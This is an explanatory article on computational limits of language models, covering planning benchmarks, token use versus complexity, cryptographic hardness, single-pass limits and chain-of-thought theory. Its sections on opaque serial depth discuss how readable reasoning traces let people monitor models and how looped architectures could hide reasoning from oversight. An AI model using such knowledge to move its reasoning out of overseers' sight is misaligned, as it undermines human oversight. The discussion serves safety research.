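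Early language models were bad at planning, including on Blocksworld, a standard test in which a robot arm rearranges stacks of labelled blocks. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) summarises how researchers interpreted the failures in 2023 and 2024. Karthik Valmeekam's group argued that the models retrieved similar-looking plans instead of tracking how each action changes the state. Subbarao Kambhampati's group argued that the models could help a planner but could not plan correctly on their own. The Blocksworld problems in PlanBench, the usual benchmark, had at most five blocks and needed at most 16 steps. Planning programs solve problems of that size immediately, so PSPACE-completeness could not have been the reason for the failures.

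The scores then rose quickly. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) wrote 360 new problems in eight domains, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld, and gave them to language models without any tools. They also ran conventional planning programs for up to 30 minutes per problem, and checked every plan with a separate program. They repeated the test with every name replaced by a random string to see how much the models relied on familiar words.

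| System | Problems solved (of 360) | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA, a common baseline planner | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a 2023 competition winner | 234 | 234 |

On PlanBench, Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97% across four datasets without a planning program, according to *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025).

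These results don't show that language models can solve PSPACE-complete problems in general, because most of the domains are much easier than general planning. In Blocksworld, a solver can always put every block on the table and then build the goal, and Corrêa and colleagues often saw Gemini do this in its reasoning. Finding the shortest plan is NP-hard, but the study accepted any valid plan. Hardness also doesn't explain all the models' failures. In the Rovers domain, where finding some plan takes only polynomial time, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 16 of 45 problems and the best planner solved 34. The language models also used far more computing power than the planners, which ran on a single processor core.

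Bohnet and colleagues did ask for shortest plans. Gemini 3 Pro found them for some problems with over 100 goal blocks, while LAMA ran into trouble at about 25 and a planner that guarantees shortest plans solved nothing within its 60-second limit. But in these problems each tower held at most one goal block, and a simple formula gives the length of the shortest plan. The solver only has to clear whatever covers each goal block and then stack the goal blocks in order, so the NP-hardness of the general problem does not come into play. When the researchers put two goal blocks in each tower, the success rate stayed at about 58%, but the share of problems with a shortest plan fell from 21% to 10%. (The 21% also fits poorly with the paper's statement that Gemini's successful plans on the simpler problems were strictly optimal.)

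### Token use and worst-case time

*LLM Complexity* (Wu, Yuan et al., 2026) found at most a weak correlation between a problem's worst-case running time and the number of tokens language models wrote on it. If worst-case complexity governed what models can do, one might expect them to write more on problems with worse running times. The study tested five open-weight models from the Nemotron, GPT-OSS and Qwen families, without code execution or other tools, on 12 textbook problems. It used lists of 10 to 100 items, with 32 random instances at each size. For each model, it compared a ranking of the problems by average output length with a ranking by worst-case time. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.008 and 0.213.

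Sorting took an average of 5,466 tokens, although an algorithm can sort $n$ items in $O(n \log n)$ steps. Subset sum, the NP-hard problem of picking numbers from a list that add up to a target, took 3,508. Finding four numbers with a given sum took 1,968, and the knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable set of items under a weight limit, took 12,421. With 80 items, the largest Nemotron model also needed more tokens to reach 50% accuracy on sorting than on subset sum. Wu and colleagues suggest that sorting takes many tokens because the model must write out the whole list, which gives errors more chances to spread.

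LLM Complexity is a proposed alternative measure of difficulty. To calculate it, researchers cut each reasoning trace short at budgets from 1,000 to 16,000 tokens, had the model answer from what it had written so far, and plotted accuracy against the logarithm of the budget. The score is one minus the normalised area under the curve, so a problem that the model solves on a small budget scores near 0. On average, the score had a correlation of 0.60 with the length of the correct answer and 0.28 with worst-case time.

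Different models ranked the 12 problems similarly under this score, with an average correlation of 0.834, but ranking by output length did equally well (0.836). The score was more stable than output length when Wu and colleagues reworded the prompts. On nine tasks about airline baggage fees, basketball trades and taxes, models agreed more closely under the score (0.941) than under output length (0.697). The score had almost no relation to difficulty labels that GPT-4o had assigned to mathematics problems. They also used the score to train a small model on easier examples first. Its accuracy on two unseen problems was 48.3%, against 46.25% for the untrained model, but results varied by about five points between training runs, so this is weak evidence of a benefit.

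The setup can't show that language models escape worst-case hardness, because the researchers generated the instances at random instead of looking for hard ones. In their sample prompt for subset sum, the numbers are 96, 11, 82, 59 and 54 and the target is 302, which is the sum of all five. Even 100 numbers below 100 have about $10^{30}$ subsets but fewer than 10,000 possible sums, so a typical target has an enormous number of solutions. An ordinary algorithm can also find one by filling in a table with at most a million entries. Subset sum is NP-hard only if the numbers can have many digits, and Wu and colleagues note that the time needed to solve it depends on the size of the target.

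The study also averaged output length over all sizes before comparing problems, so the correlations do not measure growth. Those averages include wrong answers, so a hard problem would appear to need few tokens if the model gave up on it early. With only 12 problems, a correlation of 0.2 is statistically compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.7. The comparison between sorting and subset sum does show that a problem's complexity class can be a misleading guide to token use on random inputs of moderate size.

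### Where hardness binds

In cryptography, people deliberately create instances that are hard to solve. Using an NP-hard problem is not enough to ensure this. In 1978, Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman based an encryption scheme on the NP-hard subset sum problem, and Adi Shamir broke it a few years later. The scheme's keys were easy instances disguised as hard ones, and Shamir's attack exploited the way they were disguised.

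A cryptographic scheme needs average-case hardness, meaning that an attacker must fail on almost every key the scheme generates, and it needs this at the key sizes people use. A proof that P differs from NP would establish neither. In 1995, Russell Impagliazzo described a possible world he named Heuristica, where P differs from NP but problems in NP are easy on typical inputs. The security of everyday encryption therefore rests on conjectures, which cryptographers test by looking for attacks and estimating how much computation the best ones would need.

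Lattice cryptography, which cryptographers designed to resist quantum computers, has somewhat better support. Many of its schemes rely on the difficulty of solving linear equations that each contain a small random error. Without the errors, the equations are easy to solve. Oded Regev proved in 2005 that an efficient method for solving random instances would give an efficient quantum algorithm for the worst case of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. So if those lattice problems are hard for quantum computers in the worst case, random instances of the equations are hard too. But the worst-case hardness is also a conjecture, and the lattice problems are probably not NP-hard.

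On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that solves some problems about module lattices in quasi-polynomial time. Module lattices have extra algebraic structure that makes cryptographic schemes more efficient, and the US standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA depend on them. A quasi-polynomial algorithm takes about $2^{(\log n)^c}$ steps for some constant $c$, which is far fewer than an exponential algorithm takes when $n$ is large enough. With $c = 3$ and base-2 logarithms, the quasi-polynomial algorithm would take more steps than a $2^n$ algorithm until $n$ reached about 980.

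The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that, at the sizes in the standards, the new attack needs vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which are already far beyond practical reach. However, larger keys would add much less security against quantum computers than cryptographers had believed. CIRG expects improvements to the attack soon, but considers it an open question whether they will reduce the computation needed to break real systems. It recommends continuing to adopt the standards at the highest security level each application can support, and standardising alternatives that rest on different mathematics. Anthropic reported no better attacks on unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthen the case for their security.

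Four months earlier, an attack had done the opposite, reducing the work needed at real key sizes while leaving its growth exponential. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview developed the attack in about 60 hours against HAWK, a candidate for a new digital signature standard. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the estimated work to recover a key fell from $2^{64}$ to $2^{38}$ steps for the smallest version, a factor of about 67 million, and from $2^{150}$ to $2^{108}$ for the next. The larger versions remain impractical to break. No production system was at risk, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026).

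If the conjectures hold at a given key size, they limit every attacker who has to find the key by computation, including any future AI. An AI might still discover that a conjecture is false, or that a key size is too small. Attackers can also avoid the mathematics. *Complexity no Bar to AI* lists methods that the US National Security Agency has used, including tampering with hardware in the post, exploiting software bugs and stealing private keys. It concludes that the exact difficulty of a problem like factoring is often among the least important factors in a system's security.

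## Limits of one forward pass, applied to systems that take many

The conjectures behind cryptography, if true, limit every kind of computer. Another common argument, which applies only to language models, is that a model does a fixed amount of computation for each token it produces, so it cannot solve any problem that needs more.

### A fixed amount of computation per token

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made this argument on Lex Fridman's podcast in March 2024, calling the reasoning of language models primitive because they use the same amount of computation for every token. The total for an answer is the computation for one pass multiplied by the number of tokens, whether the question is easy, hard or undecidable. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, a 2024 position paper by Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues, argues that a system that takes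 constant time per token cannot be doing principled reasoning on its own. It suggests asking a model whether a theorem follows from a set of logical statements, which is undecidable in general, and seeing whether the model takes any longer than usual to reply. *LLMs and computation complexity*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, also argues from the fixed computation per token to limits on what a model can solve.

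The argument is correct when a model must answer yes or no in a single forward pass. The amount of computation in that pass depends on the length of the prompt but not on the difficulty of the question. If answering every question of that length correctly takes more computation than one pass performs, the model must get some of them wrong, however well its developers trained it.

The conclusion doesn't carry over to a model that writes many tokens before answering. A processor also does a small, fixed amount of work per clock cycle, but it can run long computations by using more cycles. LeCun's own calculation multiplies the computation per pass by the number of tokens. In 2024 most products answered directly, so that number was usually small. In reasoning models, which became common after OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, it varies with the question and can reach many thousands.

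### Theorem 1 of *Hallucination Stations*

Sikka and Sikka turned the argument into a theorem. It states that if a prompt of $N$ tokens contains a task of complexity "$O(n^3)$ or higher", with $n < N$, then a language model or an agent based on one "will unavoidably hallucinate in its response". Their definition of hallucination includes correct answers that the model reached by accident, without carrying out the task properly.

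The proof rests on two claims. The first is that a transformer takes about $N^2 \cdot d$ operations to process the prompt, where $d$ is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. The second is the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965. Roughly, it means that computers can solve more problems when they have more time.

The theorem's condition is too broad as written, because big-O notation gives only an upper bound. Sorting, which takes $O(n \log n)$ steps, is also an $O(n^3)$ task. Sikka and Sikka evidently mean tasks that need at least about $n^3$ steps, but their estimate of the operations in one pass, $N^2 \cdot d$, is often large enough for those too. If the prompt has no more than $d$ tokens, then $N^2 \cdot d$ is at least $N^3$, which is more than $n^3$. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the model they measured, $d$ is 3,072, so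 by this estimate a single pass performs more than $n^3$ operations on any prompt up to that length.

By the time hierarchy theorem, if one time limit grows sufficiently faster than another, some yes-or-no problem is solvable within the larger limit but not within the smaller. The proof uses an artificial problem in which the input is a program, and the right answer is the opposite of what that program outputs within a certain number of steps when run on its own text. Any program fast enough to finish in that time therefore gives the wrong answer on its own text. This implies that a model answering in one pass will fail on some problems that a slower algorithm can solve, once the prompts are long enough. It does not imply that matrix multiplication or route planning is among those problems, which would require a separate lower bound for each task.

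Sikka and Sikka use matrix multiplication as an example and assume it takes $n^3$ operations. That is the count for the schoolbook method and not a lower bound, since faster methods exist. But even if $n^3$ operations were necessary, a single forward pass would perform more than that for every $n$. The prompt has to contain two $n \times n$ tables, so it has at least $2n^2$ tokens, and a pass that takes $N^2 \cdot d$ operations on $N$ tokens performs at least $4n^4 \cdot d$. The model then gets at least one more pass for each of the $n^2$ numbers in the answer. A trained model may still multiply large tables incorrectly, but a shortage of operations would not explain its mistakes.

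Sikka and Sikka add that the multiplication fails when the tables' dimensions exceed the size of the model's vocabulary, but their argument doesn't depend on the vocabulary. Two square tables as wide as Llama's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens would have about 33 billion entries in total, far too many to fit in any current prompt.

Another example asks the model to list every string of $k$ tokens that a set of $n$ tokens allows. There are $n^k$ such strings, so the list has $k \cdot n^k$ tokens. Each token gets its own pass, so the computation grows with the task. The limit is the token budget, since listing all strings of 20 tokens from a set of two takes about 21 million tokens, and any other machine would have to write just as many. Sikka and Sikka also say that a model cannot work out how many such strings there are. But the number is $n^k$, and for two tokens and a length of 100, computing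 $2^{100}$ takes eight multiplications.

The paper also reports that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct performs 109,243,372,873 operations on any 17-token prompt. Counting additions as well as multiplications, that would be enough to multiply two matrices of about 3,800 by 3,800 with the schoolbook method, although those matrices have 29 million entries and the prompt has only 17 tokens. The count also doesn't fit the paper's cost formula, $N^2 \cdot d$, which gives 887,808 for 17 tokens and $d = 3{,}072$, about 123,000 times too small. Most of the work on a short prompt is multiplying each token's numbers by the model's 3.2 billion weights, and this grows in proportion to $N$, not $N^2$.

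According to one corollary, agents often cannot check one another's work, because checking a task would take at least as long as doing it. Its main example is the travelling salesman count, which overstates the work needed. The corollary is false for matrix products, which can be checked quickly with a method Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977. For $n \times n$ matrices, the method tests whether $AB = C$ by picking a random list $x$ of zeros and ones and comparing $A(Bx)$ with $Cx$, which takes about $3n^2$ multiplications. If $C$ is wrong, each try exposes the error with probability at least one half, so the chance that twenty independent tries all miss it is less than one in a million.

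Sikka and Sikka discuss reasoning models only briefly. They leave a more rigorous analysis for later, but say that intuitively they don't believe such models escape the limit. One reason they give is that each step still has the same complexity as before, which is true but doesn't limit the total complexity of all the steps. The other is that the token budget is far smaller than many complex tasks require. The budget does constrain some tasks, but how much depends on its size, and the theorem doesn't include a budget.

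They also write that "multiple LLMs working together can obviously achieve higher abilities". Two copies of a model that pass text back and forth do much the same thing as one model reading its own earlier text. If the two copies can escape the limit, so can a single model that writes a reasoning trace, and so can the "LLM-based agent" that Theorem 1 explicitly includes.

### "Math ceiling"

Wired covered the paper in January 2026, and many other reports followed. *The Problem with “Mathematically Proven” Claims About LLMs*, an essay from Web Directions, which organises conferences for web developers, describes how the paper came to be treated as proof of a "math ceiling" for AI agents. The essay attributes this to news coverage whose headlines dropped the paper's assumptions. It says that the theorem is true of a single unaided pass and that the paper states its scope carefully, but that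 deployed agents use scratchpads, call solvers and run code, none of which the proof considers.

That is too generous to the paper, whose abstract says that models are incapable of agentic tasks beyond a certain complexity. The essay also misquotes the theorem, replacing $O(n^3)$ with $O(N^3)$ and the condition $n < N$ with $d < N$. These changes improve the theorem, because $N^2 \cdot d$ is smaller than $N^3$ when $d < N$, so a single pass would have too few operations for a task that needs $N^3$ of them. Even this version would not apply to a model that takes many passes.

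### What a single pass lacks

Llama does its 109 billion operations in a fixed number of layers, which limits the serial depth of one pass. Researchers have therefore tried to measure this depth to learn what a model can do without writing anything down.

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, Google DeepMind, 2026) defines opaque serial depth as the length of the longest chain of computation that does not pass through a step people can read. The motivation is oversight, because people can monitor a model by reading its written trace if long serial reasoning has to go through that trace. Opaque serial depth is also useful for judging capability, because it measures how much a model can do in sequence before it has to write something down.

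The paper measures a network's depth as the longest path from input to output through elementary operations, because it is not clear what counts as a layer. Each operation may combine only two numbers, so adding four numbers takes two rounds and adding $n$ numbers takes about $\log_2 n$. In the paper's worked example, a small network with one input and two layers of four units has a depth of 9, with the layers contributing 2, 4 and 3. For Google's open Gemma 3 models, the depth is 4,490 for the smallest and 11,662 for the largest, at the longest inputs each accepts. These are upper bounds, since somebody might find a shallower way to compute the same function.

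A group at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later made the definition stricter. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, allow at most $10^{26}$ gates, because a circuit of unlimited size could hold a lookup table and be very shallow. They also spell out which steps count as readable. Broadly, the tokens must keep the meanings they had when the model learned to imitate human text. For a standard transformer with $L$ layers, lists of $d$ numbers and a prompt of $S$ tokens, the depth is approximately

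$$L \cdot (4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 S \rceil + 17)$$

With GPT-3's 96 layers, 12,288 numbers per token and 2,048 tokens, the serial depth comes to 8,064. Doubling the prompt's length adds only 96. The number of operations grows at least in proportion to the prompt's length, so a longer prompt gives a model much more computation but almost no more serial depth.

Sheffield and colleagues found no open reasoning model with an opaque depth above 17,000. Developers have mostly extended serial computation by having models write longer traces. Each written token restarts the count of opaque depth, so a model that writes ordinary text has the same opaque depth over a whole answer as in one pass, even though the total number of sequential steps grows with each token.

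Other designs remove the interruption. Some experimental models feed their internal numbers straight back into the network instead of choosing a token, which multiplies the depth of a pass by the number of such steps. In a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from one token to the next, depth grows with the length of the text. Text diffusion models, which repeatedly revise a whole block of tokens, are harder to classify. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) reports that one such model has 28.6 times the depth of the corresponding ordinary Gemma if its intermediate text does not count as readable, and 1.1 times if it does.

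The question became urgent in September 2026, when The Information reported that the architecture of OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra could make its reasoning harder to monitor. Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote the Redwood paper, said that if the report was true, it might be the worst development for AI safety so far (Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). The reported technique, looping, runs the same layers several times before producing a token. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, noted that looping adds hidden computation just as ordinary layers do, and that a bigger model would have the same effect.

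OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that Astra's computation was less than twice as deep as GPT-4's. The increase over OpenAI's models just before Astra could still be considerable, because those models may have been shallower than GPT-4. Sheffield and colleagues think a two- or threefold increase is possible. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* guesses that the layers run three or four times, but OpenAI has not published the design.

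None of these figures shows how many reasoning steps a model can take in one forward pass. Most of a layer's depth goes to adding up long lists of numbers, and training may leave much of the depth unused. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention planning with uncertain outcomes as a task that low-depth circuits probably cannot solve in general, but that result is also asymptotic. The number of steps a given model can take therefore has to be measured by testing it.

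### How long a task models can do without a trace

*Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* (Ryan Greenblatt, December 2025) tests how well models solve fairly easy mathematics problems when they have to answer immediately. It reports the results as a time horizon, which is the time a person needs for problems that the model gets right half the time. The evaluation organisation METR had introduced this measure for longer tasks. Greenblatt had no human timings, so he asked Claude Opus 4.5 to estimate how long each problem would take a median participant in the AIME, an American high-school competition.

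Models before Astra had time horizons of two to three minutes without chain of thought, doubling about once a year. Astra's is much longer, though nobody knows by how much. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon*, a forum post from September 2026, describes tests on 37 sets of tasks, which included checking that the model had used no hidden reasoning tokens. The answer was a single token on 31 of the sets. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the 37, so the curve relating its success to the time humans need was nearly flat and gave an estimated horizon of two and a half hours with no meaningful upper limit.

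To get a usable estimate, the researchers invented ten more sets of tasks, lasting 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them. This lowered the estimated horizon to about 19 minutes, with an interval from 8 minutes to an hour. Leaving out the sets that Astra had almost completely solved gave 9 minutes. The researchers' own guess was 15 to 40 minutes. One commenter objected that the invented zeros largely determine the answer, and that Astra may have no well-defined horizon beyond "somewhere north of 8 minutes". This seems right. The lower figure is better supported, and it is already several times the previous level.

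The individual scores are more informative than the average. With no trace, Astra answered 89% of the questions in GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but solved only 31% of sudokus and 15% of KenKen puzzles, which are similar grids with arithmetic added. People usually solve these puzzles by eliminating possibilities, and each elimination depends on earlier ones. The science questions may need more knowledge and fewer sequential steps. The scores are roughly what we would expect if serial depth were the main limit, but the tasks differ in many other ways.

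Rohan Subramani (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, tested serial steps more directly. He wrote 24 questions, most of which chain several facts together, and put each one to Astra and to OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at least 20 times. Neither model used any reasoning tokens, and Astra did at least as well as Sol on every question. In one group of questions, the model had to work out which inventor a capital city's airport is named after, count the letters in that person's surname, and give the chemical element with that atomic number. The questions in this group differed only in how they identified the city.

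| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The farthest-downstream national capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, on the longest river through Einstein's birth city | 20% | 0% |

The difference between 70% and 62% could be due to chance with 50 attempts each, but the overall decline is clear. Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four or five steps when some of the facts are fairly rare, compared with two or three for Sol. He thinks people who knew all the facts would need less than two minutes to answer the non-puzzle questions Astra gets wrong, so an average horizon of many minutes can hide a low limit on sequential steps. Both models also scored zero on a message they had to decode from one example.

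Subramani suspects that looping explains the jump, even if Astra is less than twice as deep as GPT-4. In an ordinary transformer, the layers that hold a fact may already have run by the time the network has computed which fact is needed. A looped network runs the same layers again, which gives it another chance to retrieve the fact. If he is right, depth alone is a poor guide to how much a model can reason in one pass.

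More parallel computation also helps. In the Astra tests, the researchers appended the numbers from 1 to 500 to each prompt. The numbers carry no information about the problem and add almost no depth, but they give the network more positions to compute in. Astra's score on competition mathematics rose from 77% to 89%.

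## What reasoning traces add and what they cost

Unlike the filler numbers in the Astra tests, the tokens of a reasoning trace hold results that later passes can read and build on. This lets a network of fixed depth run a sequential computation as long as its trace.

### A running parity

Suppose a model has to find the parity of 10110 and can write intermediate results. After each bit, it writes 1 if the number of 1s so far is odd and 0 if it is even.

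| Bit read | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity written | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The last token, odd, is the answer. To write each token, the network needs only the parity it wrote last and the next input bit, which it combines using a table with four entries. The last parity is easy to find because it is the newest token. To find the next bit, the network has to work out how many parities it has already written and look up the input position that follows.

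Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, show how a transformer can match equal counts at different positions. Attention computes averages, so a position can easily obtain a count divided by its position number, but not the count itself. For example, a count of 3 is stored as 3/8 at position 8 and as 3/20 at position 20. In their construction, a position $i$ with count $k$ forms the vector $(k/i,\ 1/i,\ -k/i,\ -1/i)$, and layer normalisation rescales it to unit length. This cancels the $i$, so equal counts give identical vectors, which attention can match.

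The same method works for any procedure that only has to remember which of a fixed number of states it is in, and it takes $n + 1$ written tokens for an input of length $n$. For the cup puzzle, the model writes the ball's position after each shuffle, looking it up in a table of 600 entries (five positions times 120 shuffles). A million shuffles take about a million tokens. Repeatedly combining the shuffles in pairs instead takes twenty layers and no trace.

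Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, trained small transformers on a version of this puzzle. Networks that answered without a reasoning trace were mostly about 20% accurate, the same as guessing among five cups. Networks that wrote out the intermediate arrangements did far better. They also beat control networks that were trained to predict the intermediate arrangements but could not write them down before answering, so the extra training information does not explain the whole gain.

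### From parity to any computation

Merrill and Sabharwal extend the construction to Turing machines, the standard theoretical model of a computer, which read and write symbols on a tape one cell at a time. A language model cannot erase what it has written, so each token records only the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote, and the direction it moved in one step. Attention finds the machine's current position by adding up all the moves, then reads the tape there by finding the latest token that wrote to that cell. A computation of $t$ steps therefore takes about $t$ tokens.

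They also prove limits in the other direction. An ordinary program can imitate a transformer that writes $t$ tokens in about $n^2 + t^2$ steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. Together these results show how a transformer's power depends on the length of its trace:

- With a number of tokens proportional to $\log n$, it gains little. Under standard conjectures, it still cannot decide whether a path leads from one point to another in every network of one-way links.
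- With a number proportional to $n$, it can do every task that needs only a fixed number of states, including the cup puzzle.
- With a polynomial number, it can solve exactly the problems in P.

For idealised transformers, these results contradict Sikka and Sikka's guess that reasoning models do not escape the limit on a single pass. But the last item in the list is also an upper limit, so if P differs from NP, no trace of polynomial length can solve an NP-hard problem on all inputs. With no limit on trace length, transformers can simulate any Turing machine, as *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) notes in an overview of these results.

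Li and colleagues prove a similar theorem for circuits. To simulate a circuit with $T$ gates, the model writes the value of each gate in order, one per token. The code that marks each token's position also stores the type of the next gate and which two earlier values feed into it, so the model can fetch those values and apply the gate. This works even with a fixed number of bits per number, as in real hardware, whereas Merrill and Sabharwal let the number of bits grow with the logarithm of the length. The drawback is that the position codes contain the circuit's wiring, so the theorem allows a different network for every input length.

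The traces in both constructions look like machine code, whereas *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studies traces that look like a student's written work. The tasks include evaluating an arithmetic expression with brackets, by simplifying one operation at a time and copying down the rest, and solving a system of linear equations, by eliminating one variable at a time. All arithmetic is modulo a prime, which keeps the numbers small. If TC0 differs from NC1, no transformer of fixed depth and polynomial width can give the answer directly for every input. If the transformer writes out the steps, five layers are enough for the arithmetic and four for the equations.

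A similar result holds for dynamic programming, which fills in a table of subproblems, using earlier entries to compute later ones. A transformer of constant size can write out the whole table if it has polynomially many entries and each depends on a fixed number of earlier entries and input tokens. The theorem does not cover the Held-Karp method for the travelling salesman problem, which is also dynamic programming, because its table grows exponentially.

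### Traces that exist and traces that models learn

These theorems are asymptotic too, like those about a single pass. "Polynomial" includes $n^{100}$, and Merrill and Sabharwal say that running polynomially many passes of a large transformer is probably intractable in practice. Such theorems can also imply little at ordinary input sizes. In *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) prove that slightly longer traces always let transformers solve more problems. For example, some problem is solvable with on the order of $n^{1.01}$ tokens but not with any fixed multiple of $n$. For an input of a million tokens, $n^{1.01}$ is only 15% larger than $n$, and it does not reach $2n$ until $n$ is about $10^{30}$.

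The positive theorems also concern what networks can compute, not what they can learn through training. Merrill and Sabharwal note this limit of their own constructions, which use slightly non-standard versions of attention and normalisation. The theorems do not describe how errors accumulate along a trained model's trace, because the networks they construct make no errors.

Evidence about learning has to come from experiments. Feng and colleagues trained small transformers on a million examples each of arithmetic, equations and two dynamic programming tasks. Three-layer networks trained on worked solutions got nearly everything right, including systems of five equations whose solutions ran to about 500 tokens. Networks trained only on final answers mostly scored below 60%, even with five layers. But the researchers supplied a correct procedure in every worked example, so the experiment does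 not show that a model would discover one by itself.

### How long a trace has to be

Since generating a trace takes time and money, theorists have also tried to prove how short it can be. Barceló, Kozachinskiy and Steifer (2025) give an exact answer for transformers with one layer and hard attention in *Ehrenfeucht-Haussler Rank and Chain of Thought*. If the task is to apply a function $t$ times in a row, as in finding someone's mother's mother's mother, the transformer needs exactly $t$ written steps once the input is long enough. Adding heads does not reduce this number. Finding the position of the $k$-th 1 in a string takes $k$ steps. Models with many layers can follow several links in such a chain in one pass, as the tests of GPT-6 Astra showed, so they could need fewer written steps.

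*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that, to compute the parity of a string of bits, a hard-attention transformer with any fixed number of layers needs a reasoning trace whose length grows at least in proportion to the input's. The proof extends Hahn's argument that fixing part of the input can make an output token depend on only a few of the remaining bits. If the trace is much shorter than the input, fixing those few bits for every token determines the whole trace, and therefore the answer, while many bits are still free. Parity can't be determined while any bit is free, so a trace that short can't be enough. The paper proves similar bounds for finding a median, multiplying two numbers and deciding whether a path exists in a network.

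These bounds concern worst cases and hard attention. With ordinary attention, the four-layer transformer of Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga computes parity without any trace. Amiri and colleagues defend assuming hard attention on the grounds that heads in real language models often concentrate on a few positions, and that transformers have trouble learning parity on long strings without a trace. They leave open whether a network could learn a much shorter trace. In their experiments on strings of up to 500 bits, networks could learn traces that included only every second or third parity, but failed when the traces skipped more. Traces with dots in place of the parities helped much less.

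*Reasoning about Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel et al., 2026) uses a different idealisation, in which a network can carry only a limited amount of information from one part of the input to another in each pass. Parity needs no trace in this model, because one bit can summarise everything before a given point. Deciding whether a string has more 1s than 0s needs a trace proportional to the string's length, although a single majority gate can do it in the circuits that define TC0. So whether a task needs a long trace can depend on which features of a transformer the theorist idealises. One more robust result is that path-finding needs a trace at least proportional to the number of links, which both groups prove.

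Real models write longer traces for longer inputs. Tomlinson and colleagues found that GPT-5.2's reasoning token count grew about linearly with input length on their three tasks, and that too small a token budget substantially reduced its accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro used even more tokens. *Are More Tokens Rational?* (2026) reports linear growth for DeepSeek R1 on logic puzzles, while a related model that had to answer directly soon fell to chance or below. These results fit the lower bounds, but a model might also write long traces when the task doesn't require them. Tomlinson and colleagues note that models often use many more tokens than their bounds require.

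### One long trace or many short ones

Developers can also use a token budget for many short attempts and take a majority vote. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can be far worse than one long attempt. In the paper's task, the model is given a network made of two disconnected pieces and must say which of two endpoints is connected to a starting point. If TC0 does not contain every problem solvable with logarithmic memory, then a vote among polynomially many traces of constant length does little better than guessing, while one trace of polynomial length can always find the answer.

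The result for traces of intermediate length assumes that each step of a trace can look up the neighbours of only one point. If each piece is a single path with $L$ links, $L - 1$ look-ups are enough. With $(L-2)/2$ or fewer, the chance of being right is exactly one half, and taking a majority vote among many such traces does not improve it.

Their other example is a route with $d$ junctions in a row, each joined to the next by two roads of lengths $l$ and $2l$. With 400 junctions, their formulas imply that a single run of $960l$ look-ups succeeds more than 99.9% of the time. A run half as long is right at most 50.0006% of the time, so a vote would need over a billion such runs to be right two times in three. But the advantage depends on the number of junctions. With 100, the same bound doesn't rule out that a vote of about 19 half-length runs would be enough. The look-up rule is only a plausible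 simplification of what transformers do. However, in tests of a small trained transformer and a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, Mirtaheri and colleagues also found a range in which slightly shorter traces needed many more votes to compensate.

Longer reasoning traces are not always better. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) compared several answers by the same model to the same mathematics question. Choosing the answer with the shortest trace raised accuracy by an average of 2 to 16 percentage points over choosing at random, and choosing the longest lowered it. A likely reason is that a model finishes early when it finds a good approach and keeps writing when it doesn't. This result is compatible with a minimum trace length below which no attempt can succeed.

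### What a million tokens buy

If a model can write at most a million tokens and needs one token per step, the largest problem it can finish depends on how fast the method's number of steps grows with problem size.

| Method | Steps | Largest $n$ with 1 million tokens | Largest $n$ with 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running parity of $n$ bits | $n$ | 1,000,000 | 100,000,000 |
| Multiplying $n$-bit numbers with a Fourier transform | $n \log_2 n$ | about 62,700 | about 4.5 million |
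| Multiplying $n$-bit numbers by the schoolbook method | $n^2$ | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Multiplying $n \times n$ tables by the schoolbook method | $n^3$ | 100 | 464 |
| Held-Karp for $n$ cities | $n^2 \cdot 2^n$ | 12 | 18 |

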